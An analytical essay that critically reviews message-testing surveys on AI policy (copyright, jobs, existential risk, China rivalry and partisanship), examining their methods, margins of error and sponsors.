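Respondents in the Diffusion survey listened to recordings of five short messages in random order. While each one played, they rated its persuasiveness by moving a slider that ran from 0 to 100 and started at 50. They had to move it at least once every two seconds, according to Diffusion's *What the UK public thinks about AI*, the web edition of the study. After each recording, they rated its persuasiveness again, with time to think. Stone calls this second score the considered rating.

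The messages differed in much more than their subject:

| Message | Harm | Culprit | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | AI firms take creators' work without permission or payment | US tech firms led by billionaires | Consent and payment before training |
| Independent regulator | Risky AI tools enter the systems behind wages, pensions and doctors' appointments | "Large companies" | Legal powers for the AI Security Institute, a government body, to test, audit and switch off systems |
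| Workers | UK workers lose jobs and the profits go abroad | "Global corporations" | A seat at the table for workers and unions |
| Long-term risk | AI outpaces human control and could help make bioweapons | Nobody in particular | Safeguards that keep AI under human control |
| Innovation and growth | Hardly any | Nobody | Risk-based rules that leave room for innovation |

Stone sorted the respondents into six groups by their attitudes to AI. For each recording, the next table gives the range of the six groups' average scores while it played, the whole sample's score when it ended, and the considered rating. For copyright, the table gives the range across groups instead of the whole sample's score at the end.

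| Message | Average while listening | Score at the end | Considered rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 60–62 | 73–76 | 75.4 |
| Independent regulator | 59–61 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| Workers | 57–60 | 68.8 | 72.2 |
| Long-term risk | 53–55 | 66.1 | 70.4 |
| Innovation and growth | 64–66 | 68.7 | 67.1 |

The copyright message averaged about 61 on the live slider. Stone's advice to campaigners gives that average as 75.4, which is the message's considered rating.

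The innovation message fell from first place to last. Stone's explanation is that a hopeful message with no culprit and no concrete plan pleases people until they think about it. The order of the recordings may also have contributed, because most respondents had already heard at least one attack on AI companies by the time they rated a business-friendly message.

All the other messages scored higher on reflection than during the recording, by ten points or more on average. Much of this gap arose because the slider started at 50, so the opening seconds pulled down the average of any message that people came to like. The score at the end of the recording is a fairer baseline, and the long-term message gained about 4 points over it on reflection, rather than 16.

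Diffusion's published averages come without margins of error. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible for a slider of this kind, and the weighted sample is worth about 1,300 people, each average has this margin:

1.96 × 25 / √1,300 ≈ 1.4 points

The copyright message's 2.7-point lead over the regulator message is small but probably real. The half-point gap between the regulator and workers messages could easily be due to chance.

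The copyright argument did best among the two groups most worried about AI companies. Its considered rating was 84 among the Alarmed Populists, nearly all of whom worry about AI and hardly any of whom trust the government to control it, and 83 among the Pragmatic Sceptics, most of whom use AI but remain wary of it. The Pragmatic Sceptics and the Market Optimists disagree about business and regulation, but they ended the recording with almost identical scores of 75.6 and 75.5. Stone concluded from this that the copyright argument crosses ideological lines. On the considered rating, however, the Market Optimists fell to 70 while the Pragmatic Sceptics rose to 83.

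### The "robbery" line

Approval rose 11.6 points in eight seconds, the steepest rise in any of the five messages, as the copyright recording reached the line "That's not progress, it's robbery". Stone attributes the rise to the line's blunt moral judgement, but at an ordinary speaking pace eight seconds covers about 20 words, and the line has only five. Part of the rise must therefore come from the surrounding words, possibly including the next sentence, which calls on the government to make AI companies get consent and pay.

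The independent regulator message contains no accusation of theft, but every group's score rose by 11 to 18 points during the twelve seconds when the speaker got to the regulator's new powers. Listeners may move the slider up whenever they hear a solution.

It is also unclear what the slider measured. When the workers recording described corporations replacing British workers, two groups' scores dropped below 50. Stone reasonably interprets this as dislike of the prospect, not of the message. Stone also treats lower scores for the regulator message as a sign of concern, but describes the groups with slightly *higher* scores for the long-term message as the more concerned ones. The rise at "robbery" could therefore mean approval of the argument or a reaction to the events in it.

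The test also did not measure persuasion. Everyone heard all five messages, so Diffusion had no control group for comparing people's views on copyright law. The survey asked its policy questions twice, the second time after showing people information about how favourably the public sees AI companies. The share who strongly preferred restrictions on training without permission and payment rose from 32% to 40%, and that position's lead widened by ten points. The leads on the other five policies widened by four to eight points. This is suggestive, since the lead on creators' rights widened most, but no group answered twice without seeing the information, and people often answer more firmly the second time.

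### Messages that bundle several arguments

Even with a perfect measure of persuasion, the copyright message's score would be hard to interpret, because the message combines at least four arguments. After an opening about artists who have rent to pay and families to feed, the speaker accuses companies of robbery, blames American firms, blames billionaires, and offers a remedy. A listener who doesn't care about copyright might rate the message highly because they dislike billionaires. The 75.4 therefore reflects the theft frame, the sovereignty frame and resentment of the rich together.

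Some listeners may not separate these complaints. Stone held five focus groups with 48 people in April 2026 and mapped how they moved from a concrete subject to the value they thought was at stake. Talk of "our books and music", like talk of the rich and powerful, tended to lead to the complaint that industry writes the rules, and from there to British values and sovereignty. So for these participants the taking of books was partly a national grievance. However, Stone had discussed the copyright message with every group, and that message already sets British artists against American firms, so the participants may have been repeating the connection. Stone also coded the discussions alone, with an AI model as a cross-check.

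The workers message shows how one part of a message can weaken another. Its opening tribute to the working people who built the country raised scores by 12 points in ten seconds, a faster rise than any other message that blamed someone produced. In two focus groups of mostly professionals, five of nine participants rejected this opening as nostalgic or nationalist, though they agreed that workers need protection. An employment lawyer in one group suggested naming call centres, hospitals and warehouses instead. Her version changes only the image of the worker, so comparing it with the original would show the effect of the patriotic opening.

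An experimenter could take the copyright message apart in a factorial experiment, which varies several ingredients independently. Suppose each recording either includes or omits the word "robbery", the reference to American billionaires, and the remedy. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, with about 360 of Diffusion's 2,911 respondents hearing each. To find the effect of "robbery", the experimenter compares the 1,455 people whose version had the word with the 1,455 whose version did not. Both halves contain the same mixture of the other ingredients, so only the word differs. With the standard deviation assumed above, and ignoring the weighting, the margin of error would be:

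1.96 × 25 × √(1/1,455 + 1/1,455) ≈ 1.8 points

A sample the size of Diffusion's is thus large enough to measure how much one word contributes to a rating, if it contributes more than two or three points. Measuring the word's effect on support for a licensing law would need the much larger groups calculated earlier.

Diffusion came closer to this with another pair of arguments. Both call for reining in billionaires and wealthy corporations that use technologies such as AI, and they differ only in their endings. In the "wealth" version, the billionaires get richer at the expense of other people's jobs and wages. In the "takeover" version, the billionaires, rather than AI systems, take control of too much of people's lives and the country. Respondents chose between one of these arguments and a statement in favour of supporting innovators.

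| Group | Chose "wealth" argument | Chose "takeover" argument |
|---|---|---|
| Alarmed Populists | 91% | 85% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 77% | 81% |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 68% | 66% |
| Uncertain Middle | 55% | 55% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 44% | 41% |
| Market Optimists | 31% | 42% |

Stone writes that the takeover version did slightly better among the most populist groups, but in the results this is true only of the Pragmatic Sceptics. The wealth version did 6 points better among the Alarmed Populists, and the takeover version gained most among the Market Optimists, who are the friendliest to business. Alarmed Populists are about a fifth of the sample, or some 540 people. If half of them saw each version, the margin of error on their 6-point gap is about 5.5 points before weighting, which usually widens it, so this gap and the smaller ones could well be chance.

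The harm named at the end of the argument made little difference. In four of the six groups, a majority chose the regulation argument whichever harm it mentioned. Most of that support probably came from the shared opening about billionaires, though Diffusion did not test a version without it. If the same is true of the copyright message, the phrase "US tech firms led by billionaires" may affect its score more than the word "robbery".

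### The existential argument against its rivals

Diffusion's long-term message is a mild form of the existential frame. It warns of bioweapons, terrorism and losing our ability to intervene, but never mentions extinction. After ten seconds it scored 53.9, while the other four messages were above 61, and it briefly fell below 50 after the script ended. It then rose to 70.4 on the considered rating, ahead of the innovation message and within two points of the workers message.

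Stone concludes that arguments about long-term risk engage people who already follow the technology and largely fail to reach everyone else. That conclusion rests on a two-point difference between groups in the live averages. The considered ratings show the opposite pattern. Alarmed Populists gave the long-term risk message 77, compared with 70 from Hopeful Regulators and 68 from Market Optimists.

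In one focus group, participants dismissed the danger. One called the message "scaremongering" and compared it to the panic over computers in the year 2000, and another said people could simply pull the plug. Both doubted that the warning was true, so a campaigner might answer them with evidence. That would be harder if people believed the warning but could not bear to think about it.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) favours the second kind of explanation. It gives three reasons why warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people. Reminders of death make people defensive. Most people underestimate exponential growth, so stories of AI rapidly improving itself feel unrealistic. And people engage more readily with information they can connect to their own lives, which nobody can do with an event that has no precedent.

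The 1983 television film *The Day After* is an obvious counterexample, because it affected public opinion although it too depicted an unprecedented catastrophe, nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its audience knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that many viewers remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. They also acknowledge that nobody has tested their three mechanisms on AI. The film's effect could equally mean that a vivid enough story overcomes all three mechanisms.

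Their own evidence is a message test that they ran on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. No theme covered creators or the use of their work. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. Market researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. A simple score for a message is:

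score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest, and ranked last or second to last of the six themes in most demographic groups. They ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

MaxDiff has an advantage over a slider because people cannot give every message a high mark. But every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores across all 18 messages must average zero, however good or bad the messages are. A hypothetical respondent who finds four messages persuasive at 74, 73, 72 and 71 out of 100 will pick the last as least compelling every time, and if most people share that slight preference, it will score far below the others. The method can reliably show that people prefer messages about jobs, but not that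 warnings about existential risk have no effect on them. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction raised people's assessment of the danger, which suggests that a message that ranks low can still have an effect.

The study also tested only three messages per theme, though each message appeared about 3,500 times. One mental health message, in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt reality, did so badly that it pulled down the average for the whole theme. Without it, the theme's average was zero, in the middle of the range. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme matters more than the wording, and the children's messages, which all did similarly well, support this. But the mental health result shows that a single message can move a theme most of the way down the table, and three better messages about extinction might have moved that theme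 up.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, used a stronger design. In a preregistered trial published in March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. On an index of mobilisation, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. Because the top score is exactly 100, the index probably measures each message relative to the most effective one. If so, the 14 means that reading about extinction produced much less willingness to act than reading about environmental harms, not that 14% of the people who read about extinction were willing to act.

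More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. This figure doesn't measure how much the messages increased signing, since many British adults would sign such a petition without reading any message first.

### Which everyday harm does best

In all three tests, an argument about some present-day harm did better than the existential argument, but the top argument differed from test to test. Jobs came first in the American MaxDiff test, third on Diffusion's considered rating and well behind the environment in Social Change Lab's trial.

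This is partly because the tests collected different kinds of answers. Trippenbach and colleagues held focus groups in which people said they cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics. Many thought they had to retrain or protect their position themselves. A message about jobs can therefore be the most compelling on a list and still produce fewer signatures than its popularity would suggest. The campaigners' advice in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* to lead with jobs is based on what people found compelling, although the researchers wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative.

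The evidence on harm to children is harder to interpret. It came second in the MaxDiff test, and Trippenbach and colleagues point out that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of the teenager Adam Raine and the lawsuit that followed. They acknowledge that search data are volatile, and the data cannot show whether the people searching wanted more regulation. Harm to relationships did poorly in the British trial, but that category is wider than harm to children, and an adult who falls in love with a chatbot probably attracts less sympathy than a child who does.

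Most of the disagreement comes from which messages each test included. Copyright won Diffusion's test but was missing from the MaxDiff test, and environmental harm won Social Change Lab's trial but was missing from the other two. No test has compared the winning messages with each other. Only jobs and the existential argument appeared in all three tests. Jobs scored higher each time, though by less than two points on Diffusion's considered rating.

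Social Change Lab's trial may not have included a message about creators' work either. The lab's funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, gave job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risks as examples of the harms it would compare, but not harm to creators' work. The proposal was for about 1,600 people in eight groups, or roughly 200 per group. The published trial was more than twice as large as planned.

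Anger was the only emotion in the trial that predicted willingness to act, which may still matter for the theft frame. Accusing a company of theft should provoke anger more easily than describing a distant catastrophe, and the moral texts that Kodapanakkal and colleagues tested did make readers angrier. But the link between anger and willingness to act is a correlation among people who read about other harms, and some of them may have been angry about AI already. Environmental arguments also have a practical advantage over copyright arguments. Opponents of a local data centre can attend a planning meeting and sometimes stop the project, whereas a reader who is angry about copied novels has no obvious next step.

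### Samples, outcomes and sponsors

The table sets out the five projects. The last two produced advice on how to present the issue rather than a ranking of harms.

| Project | Participants | What it recorded | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | 2,911 British adults | Ratings from 0 to 100 | Copyright | Innovation, with long-term risk fourth of five |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Most and least compelling message | Jobs, then children | Existential risk |
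| Social Change Lab | 3,467 British adults | Willingness to act | Environmental harm | Extinction |
| FrameWorks Institute | 8,255 people | Attitudes and policy support, among others | – | – |
| Engagious | Focus groups | Discussion | – | – |

The organisations behind all three rankings had an interest in the result. The Minderoo Foundation paid for Diffusion's study, which ends with advice on how to win support for a stronger regulator. Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, the campaign agency Blue State, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They believe the danger of extinction is real, so they had no wish to play it down, but they also argue in their paper that talking about it is bad strategy, and their test supported that argument. Social Change Lab's donors include the Climate Emergency Fund, and environmental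 harm ranked first in its trial. Registering the plan in advance limits how far a preference could have influenced the analysis, but not the choice of harms or the wording of the texts.

A sponsor is most likely to influence the results through the wording of the messages. Whoever writes them can give a favoured argument a human victim and a clear remedy, and leave a rival argument abstract. Diffusion's copyright message has a victim and a remedy, while its long-term message has neither a victim nor a culprit. The five-point gap between them therefore reflects how well the messages were written as well as how much their subjects appeal to people. Stone concludes that naming an actor, a harm and a remedy is the strongest predictor of a message's success. Five messages are too few to establish that, particularly when the only one with no harm and no culprit is also the only one that defends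 industry.

### Choosing an order instead of a winner

The FrameWorks Institute's programme ran from December 2022 to August 2024. All its experiments concerned bias in AI systems, so they don't help rank the theft argument. The institute advises communicators to move away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harm, and to explain how people can design AI openly so that it reduces bias and serves the public. The advice on inevitable harm agrees with Diffusion's finding that scores rise when a speaker reaches a remedy. Stone would agree with the advice on corporate interests if it means that advocates should stop repeating the industry's own story. But if it means that they should spend less time on corporate greed, it contradicts Stone's advice to name a handful of American billionaires as the villain.

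Engagious, an American message-testing firm, held focus groups in the summer of 2026 and favoured a sequence of arguments that ends with catastrophe. This may be compatible with the existential argument's poor results elsewhere. All three rankings presented that argument alone, and in Diffusion's test it did worst in its opening seconds and better after people had thought about it. People who have just heard about a harm that already exists may find a warning about a larger one easier to believe. Focus groups are a weak test of this idea, though, because they are small, the participants influence one another, and a group that hears one sequence cannot show how people would have responded to another.

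The order also matters to campaigners because winning people's attention with an everyday harm could lead to broader regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues hope a scandal over chatbots and children will spill over into safety testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and whistleblower protection, all of which would also help against catastrophic risks. They admit that such campaigns could stop at age limits or symbolic bans. The spillover from the theft argument looks smaller still, because a licensing law would pay novelists without giving any regulator the power to test a dangerous system. A rule that made companies disclose their training data would do somewhat more, since it would at least open part of their work to inspection.

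Diffusion's data could already show whether a warning about catastrophe works better when it comes last. The five recordings were played in random order, so about 580 respondents heard the long-term message first and about 580 heard it last. If the earlier messages strengthen the warning, the second group should have rated it higher. With groups of that size, a difference of three points or more would probably be detectable.

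## Experiments that name a foreign rival

Diffusion's survey also included a cleaner test of naming a foreign country than its copyright message, whose score cannot show how much blaming American firms added. Diffusion randomly split respondents into three groups and asked how important it was to them that the United Kingdom develop its own AI capabilities. One group saw only that question. For the second group, the question ended "rather than relying on technologies from the United States" (the US wording), and for the third, "before China does" (the China wording).

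### Three wordings in Britain

The table shows the share of respondents who answered "extremely important" or "very important", grouped by the party they said they voted for in 2024. The group sizes are estimates based on each party's share of the sample.

| 2024 vote | Plain question | US wording | China wording | People per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 53% | 63% | 55% | 925 |
| Labour | 60% | 69% | 60% | 305 |
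| Conservative | 59% | 69% | 70% | 135 |
| Reform UK | 50% | 64% | 70% | 120 |
| Green | 39% | 59% | 31% | 55 |

The 10-point rise under the US wording is almost certainly real. With about 925 people per version, the margin of error on the difference is 4.5 points, or about 6.5 after allowing for Diffusion's weighting. The 2-point rise under the China wording could easily be due to chance.

Diffusion goes further and says that mentioning the wrong competitor to the wrong audience "backfires". Its evidence is the fall among Green voters from 39% to 31% under the China wording. Only about 6% of respondents had voted Green, which leaves roughly 55 in each group:

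1.96 × √(0.39 × 0.61 / 55 + 0.31 × 0.69 / 55) ≈ 0.18, or 18 points

The true effect could therefore range from a 26-point fall to a 10-point rise, and weighting widens that range. Diffusion attributed falls of 3 and 4 points among the Market Optimists to sampling error, and it should have been as cautious here. Among the survey's larger group of Green supporters, the 16% or so who intended to vote Green next time, the China wording lowered the figure by only 3 points, from 37% to 34%, and the share answering "extremely important" rose from 12% to 13%.

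Some of the party differences are statistically significant. Among 2024 Green voters, the US wording scored 28 points higher than the China wording, a gap that remains significant after allowing for weighting. Among 2024 Reform voters, the China wording scored significantly higher than the plain question, by 20 points, but its 6-point lead over the US wording is well within the margin of error. That lead was 12 points among people who intended to vote Reform, so a preference for the China wording over the US wording is plausible but unproven.

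Diffusion calls the China wording polarising, but the combined share giving the two lowest answers rose by only one point. The share answering "not very important at all" rose from 7% to 10%, while the share answering "slightly important" fell from 10% to 8%. The share answering "extremely important" rose from 25% to 32%.

### Dependence, rivalry and rules

Diffusion says that only the country changed between versions, but the US wording is about dependence and the China wording is about a race. Britons may care more about dependence than about a race, whichever country is involved. Adding two versions, "rather than relying on technologies from China" and "before the United States does", would separate the effect of the country from the effect of the argument.

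The US wording may have worked partly because it reminded people of companies, or a president, they already disliked, and not only because it named a foreign country. In Diffusion's focus groups, a health service data analyst in Leeds said she objected to a way of using technology and power that happened to be concentrated in California. A grandmother in Birmingham doubted that Donald Trump shared her values. In the survey, "AI technology companies" had a net favourability of −24, and "US AI technology companies" had −33.

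None of the three versions mentioned regulation. Someone persuaded by the US wording might want public money for British laboratories, limits on foreign suppliers, or looser rules so that British companies can catch up. Looser rules would directly hurt the writers' cause, because the same survey's argument against creators was that access to their work keeps the UK competitive. Arguing that Britain needs its own AI may therefore also persuade some people that British developers need access to writers' books.

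Diffusion claims that messages about dependence on America outperform messages about existential risk. It traced 282 chains of reasoning in its focus group transcripts and concluded that talk of sovereignty leads people to demand action, while talk of machines outpacing humans leads them to give up. This explanation is plausible, but Diffusion measured the two messages differently, so the results can't be compared directly. The US wording changed how important people thought British AI was, whereas the long-term risk message was scored for persuasiveness. Diffusion classed 13 of the 48 focus group participants as believing that action was possible, 9 as resigned and 26 as mixed, which is a small basis for a general rule.

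### The race with China as an argument against rules

In the United States the foreign rival is usually China, and politicians usually mention it to oppose regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted America to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

 

In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says it is an open secret that people in Washington can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

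Before its British test, Diffusion tested a China wording in a 2025 survey of 1,400 Californians for the advocacy group TechEquity. Diffusion's *California AI Compass* reports net importance, the share who thought it important that America advance AI minus the share who did not. This was +20 with plain wording and +35 when the question added "before China does". Among Market Optimists, though, it fell from +77 to +44, and among Alarmed Populists it rose from −39 to +2. If half of each group saw each version, there were about 98 Market Optimists and 133 Alarmed Populists per version, and the shifts have margins of error of roughly 22 and 23 points. Both shifts are probably real, but their sizes are very uncertain. There was no comparable drop among British Market Optimists.

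TechEquity's *How Californians Feel About AI* (2025) concludes that Californians do not think "winning the AI race" is the most important consideration. The wording test can't support that conclusion, since it shows only that mentioning China made American progress seem more important. Diffusion reasonably warns that opponents could use China to undermine regulation, but it did not measure support for rules under the two wordings.

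An older American experiment measured support for military AI investment. In 2018 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group then at Oxford, told all its participants that an AI arms race with China was beginning, and some then read a short article. One version urged heavy investment to stay ahead, one quoted Elon Musk on the risk of catastrophic war, and one combined the same risk with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for everyone's good. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that the article about staying ahead changed little and that only the Musk version had a clear effect, lowering agreement with more military AI investment by 27%.

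Everyone in the experiment, including the control group, had already read that a race was under way, so the article about staying ahead added little, and the result doesn't show that the race argument is weak. The result also concerns weapons and cooperation rather than regulation, although the statement on cooperation did mention common safety standards. Support for cooperation with China was almost unrelated to support for military investment (the correlation was −0.05).

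The closest test of what the China argument does to support for limits on AI has no control group. America's New Majority Project (2024), a Republican-aligned polling project, told people that slowing American development could make China and its Communist Party the world leader in AI. It then asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety, and 43% chose Chinese leadership while 36% chose rapid American development. America's New Majority Project had asked about policy beforehand, and it asked again afterwards:

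| Preferred policy | Before the China question | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit rapid AI development | 66% | 50% |
| Allow rapid AI development | 19% | 33% |

A fall of 16 points is suspect because it is far larger than the effect of most single arguments about AI. Respondents who read about a threat and then answer the same question again may guess what the pollster wants. A randomised experiment could test the result. By the sample-size formula given earlier, it would need only about 145 people per group if the effect is really that large, but about 2,250 per group if the true effect is 4 points. No one seems to have published such an experiment on support for AI rules.

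The closest randomised evidence comes from China. *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* describes an online experiment in which researchers reminded some internet users of the AI competition with the United States, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies, and the researchers think nationalism is the likely reason. The result suggests that a foreign rival can make people demand less of companies at home, though sharing data is not the same as opposing a privacy law. Cheng (2026), in *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, similarly argues that the same nationalist feelings can lead people to reject foreign AI and support domestic AI.

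### Choosing between rules and the lead

When American pollsters make people choose between safety and staying ahead of China, more of them usually choose safety. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that in an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Support was lower among Republicans than Democrats, but more Republicans chose regulation than opposed it. A Fox News poll found that eight in ten voters favoured careful development and two in ten favoured moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. The Napolitan poll described earlier found a much narrower margin for safety.

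Many voters still care about the AI race. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. Republicans are therefore probably more receptive to the China argument. People may also want the United States to lead for reasons other than fear of China. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people who knew AI applications better cared more about American leadership, even after adjustment for age, sex and education.

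Interest groups can use worry about foreign rivals to argue for different policies. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025) from TechNet, an association of technology companies, reports that 69% of voters worried that other countries were moving faster on AI and that 75% wanted a single national AI policy. Companies often favour a national policy because it would replace state laws. But the poll does not show that the worry caused the preference, and a voter could want a national policy that is strict.

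The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation showed 1,202 respondents arguments for and against a treaty on autonomous weapons before asking whether they supported it. One argument against was that the treaty could give an advantage to enemies who ignored it. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that between 60% and 64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing, while between 74% and 81% found the arguments in favour convincing. After reading both, 74% supported the treaty, with almost no difference between the parties. The programme did not measure support beforehand, so the survey shows that a majority supported the treaty despite the argument about enemies, but not how much that argument reduced support.

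Competition can also be an argument for rules. The Program for Public Consultation's questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), included an argument for testing AI systems before release that combined a warning about reckless companies, an appeal to caution and the claim that testing would strengthen confidence in American products. The argument convinced 86% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats, though the claim about American products may have contributed little.

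Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the same tension in focus groups with conservative men. Some of them feared that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. But 74% of Americans in the New Majority poll did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep one. Lundgren and Tallberg found that, among the seven countries they studied, public support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States, although public opinion constrains the Chinese government less than it does the British and American governments.

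### When AI companies are the ones complaining of copying

Theft and sovereignty arguments both appear in a dispute over distillation. To distill a stronger AI model, a developer sends it a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers until it responds similarly. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but American companies object when a competitor distills theirs.

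In September 2026, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling American models (Moon, 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*), allegedly to keep pace with American rivals (Kobie, 2026, *What is AI distillation?*). Distillation matters to Washington because it could weaken American limits on selling advanced chips to China. One American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (Reuters, 2026, *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*). Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

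China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, saying that distillation was a common way for models to learn from one another, that American companies did it too, and that Washington was applying a double standard (Chen and Li 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). In July, Beijing had already accused American firms of training models on Chinese examples, according to AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). American developers also build products on Chinese open models, and Hsiao (2026) argues from this in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that the borrowing goes both ways. But developers publish open models for others to use, so building on one is a weak parallel to copying without permission.

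The ministry's defence, that learning from something is not stealing it, closely resembles the one AI companies use against novelists. American companies are now on the other side of that argument. Writers could point out the inconsistency, but the two accusations lead to different laws. The remedy for authors is to require AI companies to get their consent and pay them, while the remedy for AI companies is tighter control of foreign customers, chips and exports, which doesn't affect the companies' own use of books. Export limits are already popular. In a 2024 AI Policy Institute poll reported by TIME, 63% of American voters, including 73% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats, wanted to make it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries such as China.

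No published study appears to have tested how the distillation accusation affects public opinion. In research on copying, people object strongly to taking something without permission, which should help the American companies, but in the poetry experiments a refusal mattered to participants only when it came from a human. The companies may therefore get more sympathy by presenting themselves as the victims than by talking about their models.

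An experimenter could tell one group about the accusation over books, a second about the accusation of Chinese copying, a third about both and a fourth about neither, then ask everyone about licensing laws and export controls. If hearing about the Chinese case raised support for licensing, that would suggest people apply the same rule about copying to everyone. If it lowered support, people would probably be siding with American companies against a foreign rival, and writers would do better to keep the two disputes separate.

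## Whether the arguments unite or divide parties

Majorities of Democrats and Republicans want more regulation of AI, but this agreement can be fragile. Many voters have no settled view on a new issue until politicians take sides, and some then adopt their own party's position. Campaigners therefore need to know how persuasive an argument is once a party has embraced or rejected it, but most surveys about AI don't mention the parties' positions.

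### Shared worries and party loyalty

Two surveys published in 2026 seem to contradict each other. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that AI "is not a polarized issue". They work at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. Of the Democrats, 48.7% thought AI very or extremely risky for society, against 47.0% of the Republicans. About 75% of each party thought it at least somewhat beneficial. (The summary puts the Republican figure for benefits at 84%, but the figures in the table add up to 75.6%.)

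Democrats had a "significant advantage" on AI in September 2026, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*. In its survey of 1,074 likely voters, 64% wanted the government to regulate AI and 26% wanted to leave it to the free market.

Both findings can hold because the Wisconsin researchers asked about the technology, whereas a party's advantage on an issue means that voters trust it more to deal with that issue. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) shows both patterns in one sample. Majorities of both parties said the government had done too little to regulate AI, but 73% of Democrats and only 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight policy areas in the survey. The gap was 75 or 76 points on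 immigration, inflation and the economy, so the answers on AI regulation probably reflect general party loyalty more than any disagreement about AI.

The Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* describes a similar split in 2025. Almost identical shares of Republicans (50%) and Democrats (51%) were more concerned than excited about AI, but the parties differed widely in how much they trusted the United States to regulate it. In the Wisconsin survey, too, the parties differed more when the question involved the government. Federal funding for AI research was supported by 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans, while industry funding was supported by 57% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans.

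Part of the Democratic advantage may have little to do with AI. Around the same time, Rasmussen also found Democrats ahead on national security and forecast an eight-point lead for them in the midterms. Opinion may also have shifted in the eleven months between the two surveys. Axios (2026) reported in May that 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats had become more positive about AI over the past year, and suggested that Trump's enthusiasm may have reassured some Republicans. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a project that measures American opinion daily, found that Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support in December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and Congress. It suggests that people may like a powerful technology more when their own party is in charge of it.

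Beliefs about AI's economic effects already follow party lines more closely. Sophie Borwein and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians on what AI would do to prices, product quality and jobs, and sorted respondents into four belief types. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that these beliefs matched existing political preferences. People who saw AI as a threat favoured heavy regulation or bans, while optimists favoured retraining and education. The researchers think ambitious politicians could easily exploit the division.

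Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, identify four things that can turn a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy field the issue ends up in. If they are right, a copyright bill should stay bipartisan for longer than a bill that ties AI to policing or racial bias, issues on which the parties already hold opposing positions.

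Many people in both parties also fear AI. In a 2025 poll described in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said AI would threaten the future of humanity.

### Why AI has not polarised voters

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested what happens when a politician takes up the subject. In October and early November 2024 they ran a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. A control group read nothing. The others read one of three short speeches by an invented politician:

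- The optimistic speech promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI.
- The pessimistic speech warned of fewer jobs, lower wages and benefits concentrated among "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced speech called the future uncertain, gave both sets of predictions and promised both kinds of policy.

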